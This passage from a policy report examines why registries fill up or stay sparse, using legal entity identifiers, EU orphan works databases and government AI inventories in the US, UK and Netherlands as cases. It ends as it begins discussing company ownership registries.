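The European Union made the legal entity identifier (LEI) a condition of trading in January 2018. Banks and brokers there must report their transactions to regulators and use the LEI to identify clients that are companies or other legal persons. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) bars an investment firm from carrying out a reportable trade for a client eligible for an LEI before obtaining the client's code. The firm must also make sure that the code has the right format, appears in the global database and belongs to that client. Verena Ross, then executive director of the European Securities and Markets Authority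 (ESMA), called the code a "precondition for clients wishing to access the EU markets" in a speech that Markets Media published as *ESMA’s Verena Ross* (2018).

This arrangement reduces the number of firms that regulators have to watch. In 2019, ESMA put the number of investment firms at about 10,000 and the number of customers at potentially several million. Regulators already supervise the investment firms and can punish them. A customer without a code faces no penalty from a regulator, but it can't place an order, so g is the value of all its trading in Europe.

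However, gatekeepers lose business when they turn people away, and they complain about it. Just before the rule took effect, ESMA announced a temporary relaxation. Regulators adjusted their systems to accept reports of trades made before the client's code existed, although ESMA said it still expected full compliance. In the trade publication Risk.net's *Maijoor defends late LEI relief amid industry frustration*, ESMA's chairman Steven Maijoor argued that announcing the relief earlier would have removed the incentive to register. He was probably right, since a client that expects to be able to trade without a code will put g close to zero.

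The Financial Stability Board counted just over 1.4 million entities with legal entity identifiers (LEIs) in 2019. It concluded that legal requirements, rather than voluntary programmes, had driven adoption up to then, and the number of LEIs rose markedly when the EU's trading rules took effect. By August 2026 the LEI database had 3,416,672 records, of which 3,157,150 belonged to active entities, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026).

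Measured coverage depends on the denominator. In 2019 only 2% to 7% of all eligible legal entities in Canada, the EU and the United States had an LEI. But in most of the countries the board reviewed, firms with LEIs reported close to 100% of privately negotiated derivatives by value. The share of derivatives is a better measure of how well the rule works, because many eligible entities, such as a bakery that never trades securities, have no use for an LEI.

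### Why 38% of the codes have lapsed

An LEI lapses if its holder doesn't confirm its details and pay for renewal each year. In August 2026, 1,195,418 codes had lapsed, or 38% of those belonging to active entities. Holders renewed 57.1% of the codes due for renewal in the second quarter, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). LEI Worldwide, which sells registrations and renewals, says in *LEI renewal* (2026) that the number of lapsed codes has risen every month since early 2022, when it was about 720,000.

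The European trading rule helps explain this, because it requires a broker to obtain a client's code and confirm that it exists and belongs to the client, but not to check that the client has renewed it. According to *LEI Status Requirements* (Perrott, 2025), regulators' systems require a current code for the firm that executes the trade but accept lapsed codes for the buyer and seller. In WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs*, Stephan Wolf, then GLEIF's chief executive, stressed that a lapsed code is still valid. For a client, g is therefore large at registration and close to zero a year later, so the renewal fee buys very little, though it may be only $50.

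Firms that need a current LEI usually have one. In EU derivatives reporting, firms that must file reports also have to renew their LEIs. ESMA told the Financial Stability Board that lapsed LEIs made up less than 1% of those appearing in the reports, on either side of the contract. About 350,000 financial and non-financial firms fall under that system, so the low rate comes from a large and varied group.

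Firms probably forget to renew more often when a lapse does them no harm. LEI Worldwide blames most lapses on ordinary disorganisation, such as reminders that go to someone who has left the company. That surely happens, but firms with derivatives to report also lose staff, and they still renew.

Differences between countries mostly fit this explanation, with some awkward exceptions:

- In India, holders renewed 78.5% of codes in the second quarter of 2026. The central bank requires companies with large debts to have an LEI, and banks may not renew or enlarge their credit without one, so the question comes up repeatedly. New registrations there also grew quickly after the requirement took effect, as GLEIF (2024) reported.
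- In China, 97.8% of codes were not renewed. Chinese firms paid nothing for an LEI in 2019, so the fee may not be the main obstacle. LEI Worldwide suspects that most of the codes came from a single large wave of registrations that nobody followed up.
- Japan had the highest renewal rate, 89.8%, although in 2019 its rules did not strictly require firms to obtain an LEI. It has only about 13,000 codes, compared with India's 369,000. The few Japanese firms that have one may be those that use it regularly.

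The figure of 38% overstates the problem for market supervision, because some lapsed entries do regulators little harm. A company might, for example, get a code for a single trade and never trade again. But a lapsed entry may also hide a change of name or a merger, and an issuer that doesn't recognise the renamed firm could give it a second code.

Regulators could close the gap by requiring a current code at every trade. GLEIF (2020) told ESMA that mandatory renewal was the only way to keep the data accurate, though the foundation receives part of each renewal fee. But a broker can't renew a client's code on its own authority, so if a client let its code lapse, the broker would have to refuse its next order, perhaps when the client badly needed to sell. For derivatives, ESMA proposed to check renewal only for the reporting firm and whoever is responsible for its report. This avoids penalising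 a firm for someone else's neglect but leaves the other party with little incentive to renew.

### Fines, safe harbours and reputation

A fine matters only in proportion to the chance that someone imposes it. The FDA has hardly ever moved towards fining trial sponsors, so the expected fine is close to zero for most of them. The effect of New York's fines for large AI developers will also depend on how likely the state is to impose them. A registry's keeper can detect missing entries more easily if it has an independent list of who should have filed. Without one, it mostly catches well-known firms and firms that registered once and then missed an update.

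A safe harbour is a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets certain conditions, and filing can be one of them. US copyright law shields websites from damages over material their users upload, but a site must first name an agent for complaints in the Copyright Office's online directory. The entry and the protection lapse after three years unless the site renews. Sites therefore have about as much reason to renew as they had to file, an incentive most LEI holders lack. The incentive is weak for firms that don't expect lawsuits, and the protection prevents other people from bringing claims they otherwise could have.

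Reputation can encourage or discourage filing, since publicity about a missing entry adds to F and publicity about an entry's contents adds to e. Campaigners' rankings may have helped to improve the reporting of European clinical trials, because patients and politicians cared about the results. Lapsed LEIs are just as public, and LEI Worldwide warns that a lapsed LEI suggests weak internal controls to anyone who looks it up. More than a million organisations have one anyway, presumably because they don't expect anyone who matters to them to look.

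### Were these registries easy cases?

Perhaps the aircraft registry and the LEI succeeded only because their registrants were easy to register and might have filed under almost any rule. Aircraft lenders and securities traders tend to be well-organised firms with lawyers. An aircraft has a serial number, a company usually has an entry in a national register, and the fees are tiny compared with the sums at stake.

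Many filers didn't think an entry was worth having. Eight months after the international aircraft registry opened, AIN's *Int'l Acft Registry Working, But Few Bizav Fans* (2006) reported that activity had been high from the start, but that business aviation users found the registry's benefits unclear. One of them, David Davis, said airlines alone would not have produced enough transactions to pay for the system, so "business aviation was tagged with the bill". The Financial Stability Board heard a similar complaint about the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The firms paying for codes, many of them small, often saw no clear benefit, while the authorities and large institutions that gained most paid little of the cost.

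Comparisons within the LEI system are better evidence, because the code and the information required are the same everywhere. In May 2019, 88% of financial instruments from EU issuers came from an issuer with an LEI, against an average of 30% elsewhere, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. One large international bank told the Financial Stability Board that 69% of its European customers had LEIs, compared with 29% of its American customers and 4% of its Asia-Pacific customers. These gaps are hard to explain by ease of adoption alone. The rules may not account for the whole difference, though, because firms in different regions also vary in other ways.

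The objection still has some force, because large firms are more likely to register than smaller ones even in the same country. In Spain, 77% of firms with more than 250 employees had an LEI, against 56% of medium-sized firms. In Italy, the figures were 40% and 27%. Some of the gap may be because large firms trade more often, but the available figures can't separate that effect from the effect of administrative capacity.

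Both registries also started with the law able to withhold something valuable, either a place in the queue for repayment or access to a market. The Financial Stability Board found that LEI coverage was still too low in 2019 for voluntary adoption to sustain itself, even though the code becomes more useful as more firms have one. A registry without such a right or market to withhold would have to rely on fines and goodwill, and even a modest filing cost could keep people away.

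## Burden: why orphan works databases stayed small

Europe's orphan works database offers registrants a legal right, much as the aircraft registry does, and charges nothing for an entry. It has stayed tiny anyway, mainly because a library or archive must do so much work before filing.

Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, and in the EU it lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Owners don't have to register, so no complete list of them exists. A library may hold a 1950s pamphlet whose author left no address and whose publisher closed decades ago. If the pamphlet is still in copyright and nobody can identify or find the owner, it is an orphan work, and the library can't get the permission it needs to scan it and put it online.

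### How the 2012 directive works

The European Union's *Directive 2012/28/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) created a copyright exception for orphan works. Archives, film and sound heritage institutions, public broadcasters, and publicly accessible libraries, museums and educational establishments may use it. The exception covers writings, films and sound recordings first published or broadcast in the EU. Photographs and drawings qualify only when they appear inside one of these works.

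Suppose an archive wants to put a 1960s magazine online. It has to go through these steps:

1. Before using the magazine, the archive searches for its owners. The European Union requires a diligent search, in good faith, for each work, and every article and picture in the magazine counts as a work. For books, the European Union's minimum list of sources includes library catalogues, authors' and publishers' associations, and the databases of collecting societies, which license works and collect fees for owners.
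2. If the archive finds some of the owners, it asks them for permission. It can use the exception only for the rest.
3. It keeps a record of the search and reports the result, usually through a national authority, to a public database run by the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO).
4. It can then copy the magazine and put it online as part of its public-interest mission. Every member state has to accept the magazine's orphan status.
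5. An owner who turns up later can end that status, claim fair compensation for past use and refuse further use. If the search wasn't diligent, the owner can also sue for infringement.

Governments can add their own sources to the minimum list. Finland's national list has 25 sources and Germany's has 229, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of the "Orphan Works Directive" 2012/28/EU* (2022). Some countries require a search of every source, while Belgium, Greece and Lithuania accept a search that leaves some out.

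### A few thousand entries, many millions of works

The database opened in October 2014. The first count below comes from a review of the first year by Britain's own Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works*. The next two are from McGuinn, Sproģe and colleagues (2021), in *Study on the application of the Orphan Works Directive (2012/28/EU)*, which the Commission paid for, and the fourth is from the Commission itself. The last appeared in a blog post by copyright specialists from the heritage sector, Wolters Kluwer's *The Orphan Works Directive is broken but the Commission won't fix it!*

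| Date | Entries | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 1,374 | Entries visible to the public |
| June 2020 | 18,649 | All entries, of which the public could see 6,903 |
| January 2021 | 6,886 | Visible entries, after the removal of British ones |
| October 2022 | 7,597 | Main works and the works embedded in them |
| March 2023 | 6,031 | Probably main works only |

One magazine accounts for most of the 2020 peak. The British Library used the exception to put *Spare Rib*, a feminist magazine published from 1972 to 1993, online. About 11,400 of its articles, letters and pictures were orphan works (Korn, Kheria and Terras, 2026, *Orphan Works, Mass-Digitisation of Cultural Heritage, and Licensing Barriers*). British institutions had 11,443 entries in total. Brexit ended the exception in Britain at the end of 2020, so the British entries came out of the database and the library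 took the magazine offline. Excluding British entries, the database had 7,206 entries in June 2020 and had hardly grown by October 2022.

Nobody knows how many orphan works European institutions hold. The British government estimated about 90.7 million for the United Kingdom alone. The British Library has estimated that 40% of its copyrighted collections are orphan works, while a study of 140 of its books found that 31% of those still in copyright were orphans. A 2001 estimate put EU libraries' holdings at more than 2.5 billion volumes, but that includes many duplicates and many books that are out of copyright. If only one volume in a thousand were a distinct orphan work, there would still be 2.5 million of them, and the database as it stood in October 2022 would cover about 0.3%.

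An institution registers only the orphan works it wants to put online, so full coverage was never the aim. Coverage would be better measured against the orphan works that institutions would publish if they legally could, but nobody has counted those. Even so, the European Commission concluded in 2022 that institutions had rarely applied the directive. It proposed no amendments, partly because a newer copyright law might solve the same problem.

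### Who pays for the search and who gains

The usual explanation for the low numbers is that the institution pays for the search but gets only a narrow and uncertain right, while other people get most of the benefit.

There is good evidence that searches were slow and expensive. Institutions told McGuinn and colleagues that a search took between one and four hours per item, and one said that it could take a year. In their survey, 76% of respondents called the resources needed a problem, 67% the time and 58% the specialist knowledge. The survey received only 87 replies, 29 of them from institutions entitled to use the exception. The British Film Institute told the government that searches cost the British Library well over £28.60 an hour, according to the Intellectual Property Office's *Management of copyright (Orphan Works and Extended Collective licensing)* (2020). At that rate, a four-hour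 search costs at least £114.

Costs like these rule out most large collections. The Scottish poet Edwin Morgan left 16 scrapbooks containing about 54,000 items. Researchers estimated that one person working full time would need nearly 15 years to search for all the owners, which is about half an hour per item. Some required sources are also hard to reach. Bournemouth University's *Orphan works* found that 75% of the sources for published books in Britain were available online, but only 42% of those for audiovisual works in the Netherlands.

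In return, an institution gets a narrow right, which lets it put a film on a website but not screen it publicly. It is more debatable whether the right is also uncertain. In *Evaluating the Orphan Works Directive*, written for Europeana, the EU's online portal for cultural heritage, Matas (2020) objected that even a completed search did not fully guarantee lawful use, and that nobody knew how much compensation an owner could claim. The European Commission replied, in effect, that a search happens once and then gives legal certainty. It also pointed out that owners seldom reappear. Of the 40 survey respondents who answered the question, 85% said that owners never or rarely ended a work's orphan status.

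The expected payout is therefore probably small, but an institution needs some legal knowledge to be confident of that. McGuinn and colleagues found that the institutions that successfully used the exception had lawyers or other copyright experts on staff. One heavy user also relied on outside donors to pay for its digitisation.

An institution can also skip the search, put the work online and take it down if the owner complains. About 27% of the universities that replied to the British government said they took a risk-based approach of this kind to copyright material. If owners rarely complain, searching for them and registering the work takes a lot of effort to guard against a small risk.

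Much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing for the search. Readers get free access, and other libraries with the same book can rely on the entry instead of repeating the search. A library values the benefit to readers because serving them is its job, but it could serve them with the same money by scanning out-of-copyright books, which need no search. In the filing inequality, the cost of filing is therefore high and the direct benefit low, and no one fines a library for leaving a work unscanned.

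Most of the work in registering an orphan work is finding out facts about somebody else's property, and filling in the form is a minor part. Some users found the database awkward for large uploads, but institutions mostly blamed the directive's requirements for the database's limited use. AI developers would have less research to do when registering their own models, because they already know who trained a model and roughly how much computing it took.

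### Late laws, narrow scope and the British licences

Late national laws explain some of the slow start. Only 14 member states met the October 2014 deadline, but all member states had laws in place by mid-2016. The delay can't explain why the number of non-British entries in the database barely changed between 2020 and 2022.

The directive's narrow scope is a more plausible explanation for the databases' small size. Half of the institutions surveyed wanted the directive to cover free-standing images such as photographs, posters and postcards. But institutions also registered very few of the books, newspapers and films that were already eligible.

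On 29 October 2014, the day the exception took effect in Britain, the government also opened a much broader licensing scheme, promising access to more than 91 million works, according to Managing IP's *UK launches orphan works licensing scheme*. Anyone can apply to use any kind of orphan work, commercially or not. The applicant searches for the owner, and the Intellectual Property Office checks the search. When the scheme opened, the application fee ran from £20 for one work to £80 for thirty, the maximum per application. The licence cost 10p per work for non-commercial use and a market rate for commercial use. It is valid only in the United Kingdom and lasts up to seven years.

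The office licensed 247 works in the scheme's first year and 828 in total by April 2019, fewer than the government had forecast. After about ten years the register listed 1,832 works, according to Korn and colleagues, and licence fees had brought in £53,744. The count of works may include some whose applicants withdrew. The Intellectual Property Office's *Orphan works licenses in the UK* (2020) reported that the office had refused none of the 222 applications made by August 2020, so refusals did not keep the register small.

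The British scheme's wider scope did not produce large numbers of licensed works. Still images made up 652 of the first 828, however, which suggests that the EU's exclusion of standalone images kept some works out. The comparison is imperfect because the British scheme charges fees and the EU exception doesn't. Korn and colleagues blame the low numbers on the fees, the time limit and the restriction to one country, which is a serious drawback for a website.

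For non-commercial projects, though, the search probably costs more than the licence. Licensing 11,400 works from the magazine *Spare Rib* would have needed 380 applications and cost about £31,500 for seven years. Searching for its 4,558 contributors, at one hour each, would have cost about £130,000 at the rate quoted for the British Library.

The scheme does suit people who need one particular work enough to justify a few hours of searching. The Hayward Gallery in London licensed orphan works for a 2015 exhibition that drew 26,000 visits, and another licence covered a poem read at the centenary of the Battle of Gallipoli.

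### Demand and the out-of-commerce works portal

Perhaps institutions had little interest in putting twentieth-century works online. The European Commission noted that many lacked the money, staff or technical ability for large digitisation projects. If so, an easier search would have changed little.

A later EU scheme offers a partial test. A 2019 copyright directive set up a separate procedure for out-of-commerce works, which are no longer on sale through the usual channels. These include practically all orphan works and many works with known owners. An institution must make a reasonable effort to check that the work is not on sale, but it doesn't have to look for the owner. It then needs a licence from a collecting society that represents enough owners of that type of work, and the licence also covers owners who are not members. If no such society exists, the institution can rely on an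 exception to copyright. Either way, the work must be listed on a second EUIPO portal for six months before the institution can publish it, and the owner can opt out at any time.

Institutions have registered about 2.7 million works on this portal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Out-of-commerce regime does not solve access to 20th century heritage*, another post from the heritage sector. About 1.1 million of them (40.1%) are from Slovakia. In June 2020, more than four years after its orphan works law took effect, Slovakia had four entries in the orphan works database.

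That contrast is hard to explain by a lack of demand, at least in Slovakia. The search may not have been the only obstacle, because the newer procedure also covers more works and allows bulk licences. Still, the orphan works directive requires the institution to look for the owner, whereas the newer procedure leaves owners to come forward if they object. Only 394 owners have opted out of registered works. The three countries that use the portal most spend about €1.2 million of public money a year on licences, or roughly half a euro for each work they have registered, which is far less than the cost of an hour of searching.

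### Why 2.7 million entries are not 2.7 million works online

An entry on the out-of-commerce portal gives notice that an institution may publish a work after six months, but it doesn't prove that anyone has scanned the work or put it online. In Luxembourg, the national library (BnL) lists titles on the portal, waits six months and publishes those to which nobody has objected. It put an initial 4,000 works online in February 2026. The total on the portal doesn't show how often listed works are published in other countries.

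Access has also improved unevenly. Slovakia, the Netherlands and Czechia account for 92% of the entries, and 11 member states have none. Only 10.43% of the material in Europeana's whole collection dates from 1950 to 1999, and the distribution by period looks much as it did in 2015. This share is an imperfect measure, because Europeana lists only what institutions contribute, and the number of works can grow while the share stays constant. But if the portal had made late twentieth-century works widely available across Europe, the share should have risen noticeably.

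One problem is that the burden has shifted from searching to negotiating. If a representative collecting society exists, an institution can't use the exception even when talks with the society fail. Some talks have taken up to four years, which only large institutions can sustain. According to Wolters Kluwer, some societies show little interest because they gain little by granting a licence and lose nothing by withholding it. This is the heritage sector's account, but publishers and collecting societies agree with it about some other faults. The BnL and associations of publishers, collecting societies and libraries signed an open letter complaining that technical limits on the portal made it harder to declare works.

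### The rights holders' case for the search

Copyright owners have good reasons to want a search before anyone uses their work. European Visual Artists, an association of collecting societies, gave some of them in its response to the European Commission's *Survey on the Application of the Orphan Works Directive* (2020). A digital image easily loses the data that identifies its maker, and an institution may then wrongly label it an orphan. The association therefore opposed extending the directive to more kinds of images. It also warned that institutions could mistake anonymously published works for orphans.

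Evidence from Britain gives this worry some support. A society representing more than 100,000 visual artists told the Intellectual Property Office that nobody had contacted it during a diligent search. BAPLA, an association of picture agencies, had received 58 search requests, although the office had licensed 652 still images. One request might cover several images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some applicants never contacted BAPLA, an obvious place to look.

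The office replied that no owner had come forward over any licensed work in the scheme's first five years. By August 2020, people had made 20 claims through the register's contact form, and none had led to compensation. The European Commission found the same disagreement across Europe. Some people take the lack of claims as proof that searches work, while others think owners rarely learn that anyone is using their work. The low numbers of claims and of opt-outs from the newer portal fit both views.

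Rights holders also argue that a work loses all its future value once it is freely available online. If so, taking it down later doesn't undo the harm, and the search has to come first. This argument is strong for a working photographer who still sells prints, but much weaker for someone who wrote a letter to *Spare Rib* in 1975 and never expected to earn anything from it. The directive requires a separate search in both cases.

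European Visual Artists defended the search but accepted that most institutions lack the trained staff for it. It preferred collective licences, which would spare institutions the search and pay more artists. Many in the heritage sector also want licences that are easier to get, but they object to giving a collecting society a veto over works by people it may not represent.

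## Enforcement: registries of government AI systems

Government agencies that must list their own AI systems have no formal right to opt out, whereas a library is allowed to leave a work unregistered if searching for its copyright owner is too expensive. The agencies also have no competitors who could profit from reading the entries. Their registries still have substantial gaps, so orders alone are not enough to fill a registry.

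Enforcement requires a named body that knows who should file, notices who hasn't, and can impose a consequence. The body also has to use its power now and then, which the FDA has not done with its fines for late trial results. Because one government department rarely fines another, registries of government AI systems depend on other consequences, such as making a minister explain missing entries to parliament or making an agency switch a system off.

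### The first American inventories

In December 2020 an executive order required US federal agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, share the lists with each other and publish them. Agencies could leave out classified uses, sensitive uses and research. Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, collects the lists. Each entry is a "use case", a particular task for which an agency uses AI.

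An academic audit in 2022 looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out two executive orders and a law on AI. The auditors could verify that fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements had been met. Of up to 220 agencies they checked for AI inventories, nearly half had published none, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. But the auditors relied on public information, so they would have missed an inventory that an agency had sent only to OMB.

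Congress's auditors had access to those unpublished lists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies, of which 20 had reported 1,241 uses for fiscal year 2022. GAO compared each inventory with the official template, ran electronic checks for missing and duplicate data, and questioned officials. It found gaps or errors in 15 of the 20 inventories:

- Thirteen agencies had left out required facts, such as the office responsible or a contact.
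- For 346 uses, agencies had not given the stage of development.
- Nine agencies had listed a total of 277 research projects, which the instructions excluded.
- The State Department later withdrew 15 entries because they were not AI.

This method checks the entries agencies made but can't detect systems they left out. Five agencies passed because all their entries were complete, but they may still have had unlisted systems.

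GAO asked the 15 agencies to correct their inventories, but it can only recommend changes and report to Congress. When it checked on progress between March and August 2024, at least eight departments had not yet fulfilled its request. Homeland Security had offered its 2023 inventory as proof of improvement, but GAO found that gaps remained.

### Why the count rose to 3,611

The number of listed uses has since grown quickly. The counts below for 2022 come from GAO, and those for 2023 come from Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives OMB's totals for the last two years.

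| Year | Uses listed | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,241 | 20 large agencies, including 353 uses not made public |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 agencies |
| 2024 | 1,757 | OMB's total |
| 2024 | about 2,130 | The total implied by Brookings' percentages |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 56 agencies that submitted an inventory |

The increase in 2025 was either 105% or 69%, depending on which 2024 total is used. The two totals probably differ because some agencies filed or revised their entries after OMB's first count.

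Much of the change in the number of reported uses comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA listed 390 AI uses in 2022, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the latest jump did not reflect any major change in the agency's use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to include research projects it had previously left out. By Brookings' figures, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the government's increase in reported uses in 2025.

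Some of the growth is surely real. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) followed 11 agencies and found that their listed uses nearly doubled in a year, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, so that rise didn't come from new agencies joining. OMB also says more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees by 2025. But OMB clarified its instructions in 2024 and 2025, and better reporting would have raised the counts too.

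OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) improves on earlier instructions by requiring an agency that uses no AI to tell OMB and post a notice on its website. OMB can then distinguish an agency with nothing to list from one that ignored the request. The guidance also reduces the reporting burden by letting agencies certify 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, without a separate entry for each office.

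The guidance sets no penalty for filing late or not at all. After a 43-day government shutdown, OMB moved the publication deadline to 28 January 2026. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its inventory on 10 February, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), and revised it in April and May.

OMB has no independent count of the AI systems agencies use. Purchase records could supply part of one, because contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies explained how the system was developed. An auditor could look for payments to AI vendors that match no entry in the inventory, although this would miss systems that agencies built themselves.

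### Agencies choose their own risk label

The strongest consequence in the American system applies only to "high-impact" uses, where AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for these uses or end them. But each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact, and the safeguard requirement gives it a reason to avoid the label.

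Agencies labeled 445 uses high-impact in 2025, about 12% of the total. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed ones lacked some required information about risk, such as testing or a way to appeal. That figure includes uses whose safeguards agencies described as still in progress, so it doesn't mean that 85% had no safeguards. Around the April deadline, several agencies added detail to their inventories and, in some cases, removed the high-impact label.

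Offices also apply the "high-impact" label inconsistently. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one labeled it high-impact. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that a use was not high-impact whenever its output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labeled similar uses high-impact.

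There is less evidence of wholesale relabelling. Brookings matched entries from 2024 and 2025 by agency and name, and found that 175 uses in the earlier administration's risk categories were still classed as high-impact a year later. Another 32 had lost that status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and eight had gained it. This method would miss any system an agency had renamed, and several agencies omitted the identifiers that would have allowed matching without names.

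If the label triggers burdensome duties, someone other than the registrant needs to check it. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies, sometimes do this. The Small Business Administration told GAO that it had no AI uses in 2022. By September 2026 its inspector general was calling for better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). GAO and Congress had already criticised the agency over AI, which suggests that criticism alone had not been enough.

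### Britain's transparency records

The British government has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for public bodies to describe their algorithmic tools and how these affect decisions about citizens. It announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the form, according to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*.

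Accounts differ on when the duty began. Hess-Rheingans, Hart and colleagues, officials who ran the rollout, give 2024 in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives 2025. The UK government published its policy on which bodies and tools the duty covered, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, only on 17 December 2024. Before then, outsiders would have struggled to tell which records were overdue.

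Few records appeared at first. In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, reported that there were only 33 by that January. It warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk.

The government then committed to having departments publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool they had identified as of March that year. Departments met the target, and the OECD article put the total at 125 records in 2026, nearly four times the number in January 2025.

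That is a large improvement, but the government measured it against a list that the departments drew up themselves, so a department that overlooked a tool in March could still meet the target. The target also left out the public bodies attached to departments, although the duty covers many of them. The British total can't be compared directly with the American one, because the British duty applies to tools already in use, while the American inventory includes pilots, plans and retired systems.

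### Amsterdam, Helsinki and the Dutch national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened what were thought to be the world's first public AI registers in September 2020 (Wray, 2020, *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems*). Helsinki listed only four chatbots and a system for managing library stock, while Amsterdam listed only three tools, one of which estimated the probability that a holiday rental was illegal (The Next Web, *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers*). Because city agencies took part voluntarily, the registers would not be comprehensive (The Batch, *Transparency for Smart Cities*).

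The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022 with 109 algorithms. It held 291 by mid-February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024). The four largest cities had filed 118 of those and about forty other municipalities had filed between one and five each, but most municipalities had filed nothing.

A large majority of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, backed a motion to make registration compulsory for new high-risk algorithms in central government. The motion's sponsor, Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, complained that government bodies made little use of the register, according to the trade publication Computable. Further motions followed, and the government told the house that ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

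Ministries first had to find out which algorithms they used. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2024), the finance ministry explained that each organisation lists all its algorithms, decides which belong in the register and starts with those that affect people most. The tax authority had 13 entries at that point. By its 2025 update it had identified 84 "impactful" algorithms, dealt with 39 of them and published 35 entries, so Parliament could see that more than half remained. The ministry's benefits agency, whose false accusations of fraud helped bring down the government in 2021, planned to finish only in 2026.

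The register had 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Only 41 were for high-risk AI systems, while 653 were for impactful algorithms and slightly more than half were for "other" algorithms. The total could therefore grow a lot without covering the most important systems any better.

The dashboard also lists the missing public bodies by name. About 200 of the 342 municipalities had published something, roughly 80 had joined without publishing, and nearly 60 had not joined. That is a big improvement on early 2024. But 22 of the 25 regional health services had not joined, despite appearing on the same public list.

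A register may need only a few readers to support enforcement, if they include people who can demand an explanation. In the Netherlands, members of parliament appear to have done more than the general public to get the register filled. Critics often object that few citizens read such registers. The dashboard counts organisations and descriptions but not readers, so it can't show whether the critics are right.

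### Deadlines, central teams and named absentees

The timing of the Dutch entries is the best evidence that deadlines increase registration. The register grew by 272 descriptions between July and December 2025, or about 54 a month, with the largest increase, 81, in December. Over the next five months it grew by 135, or about 27 a month. The ministries' deadline probably caused much of the December peak, since governments don't suddenly start using more algorithms that month. There was a similar rush to register clinical trials before the journal editors' deadline in September 2005.

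A stronger test would compare ministries, which had promised to finish by December, with municipalities, which had not. If entries peaked for ministries but not for municipalities, the deadline would be the likely cause. The published monthly totals combine the two groups, so they cannot be used for this test.

Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* found that 19 of 24 large American agencies met the deadline for posting their plans to comply with AI rules, and the other five posted theirs within several weeks. Agencies had by then appointed chief AI officers, so a particular person was responsible. Each plan is a single document, however, and is easier to produce than an inventory of every system.

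The effect of a central team is harder to isolate. Britain had one both when records were scarce and when they multiplied, which suggests that a team achieves little without a firm deadline. But the team also needed time to explain the form and help departments complete it, so some of the later records may have come from its earlier work. The effect of naming bodies that fail to register is just as uncertain. Dutch municipalities registered in much larger numbers while parliament was also pressing for registration and preparations were under way for the EU's AI law, which has its own database of high-risk systems. None of the three countries left a comparable group of agencies outside its rules against which to measure these effects.

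### Unclear definitions and secret systems

Agencies blame many of the errors on unclear instructions. They have a point, because two US laws passed within a few years of each other define AI differently. Some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses, and others didn't. Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that the form had no suitable answer for some of their systems, so they entered "FDA approved" as the stage of development. The State Department included research projects because it expected them to go into use later.

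The UK government deliberately chose a wide definition that covers statistical models and other complex algorithms as well as AI. This leaves departments less room to argue that a system falls outside the rules, but it may also produce more entries about trivial tools. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies to include a use when in doubt.

Unclear definitions can't explain all the errors. An agency knows which office runs a system it has listed, yet 13 American agencies left out facts of that kind. Some errors came from carelessness, as officials at the US Agency for International Development admitted about the research projects they had listed.

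The case for secrecy is stronger for police tools, since a suspect could exploit a detailed description of one. Britain allows exemptions for law enforcement, safety, commercial interests and processes that people could game. OMB lets agencies withhold uses from the public where the law permits, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. If only some details are sensitive, agencies must publish the rest.

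Agencies can withhold an entry from the public without weakening enforcement if the registry's keeper can still see it. Of the 1,241 American government uses of AI in 2022, agencies kept 353 off their public lists or didn't say whether those uses could be released, but OMB had a record of all of them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, by contrast, don't have to submit inventories. Dutch justice bodies that withhold an algorithm to protect criminal investigations keep an internal record of it, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. An outside auditor with access to those records could check whether the exemptions are justified.

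## Accuracy: what company ownership registries show about data quality

When an agency lists an AI system under the wrong risk label, the registry covers more systems but becomes less accurate. Company ownership registries have the same problem on a much larger scale, and some filers have strong reasons to lie.

Suppose Larkfield Trading Ltd, an invented company, files an entry naming John Smith, born in March 1975, as its owner. The company counts towards coverage as fully as any other, but its entry can fail on every part of data quality:

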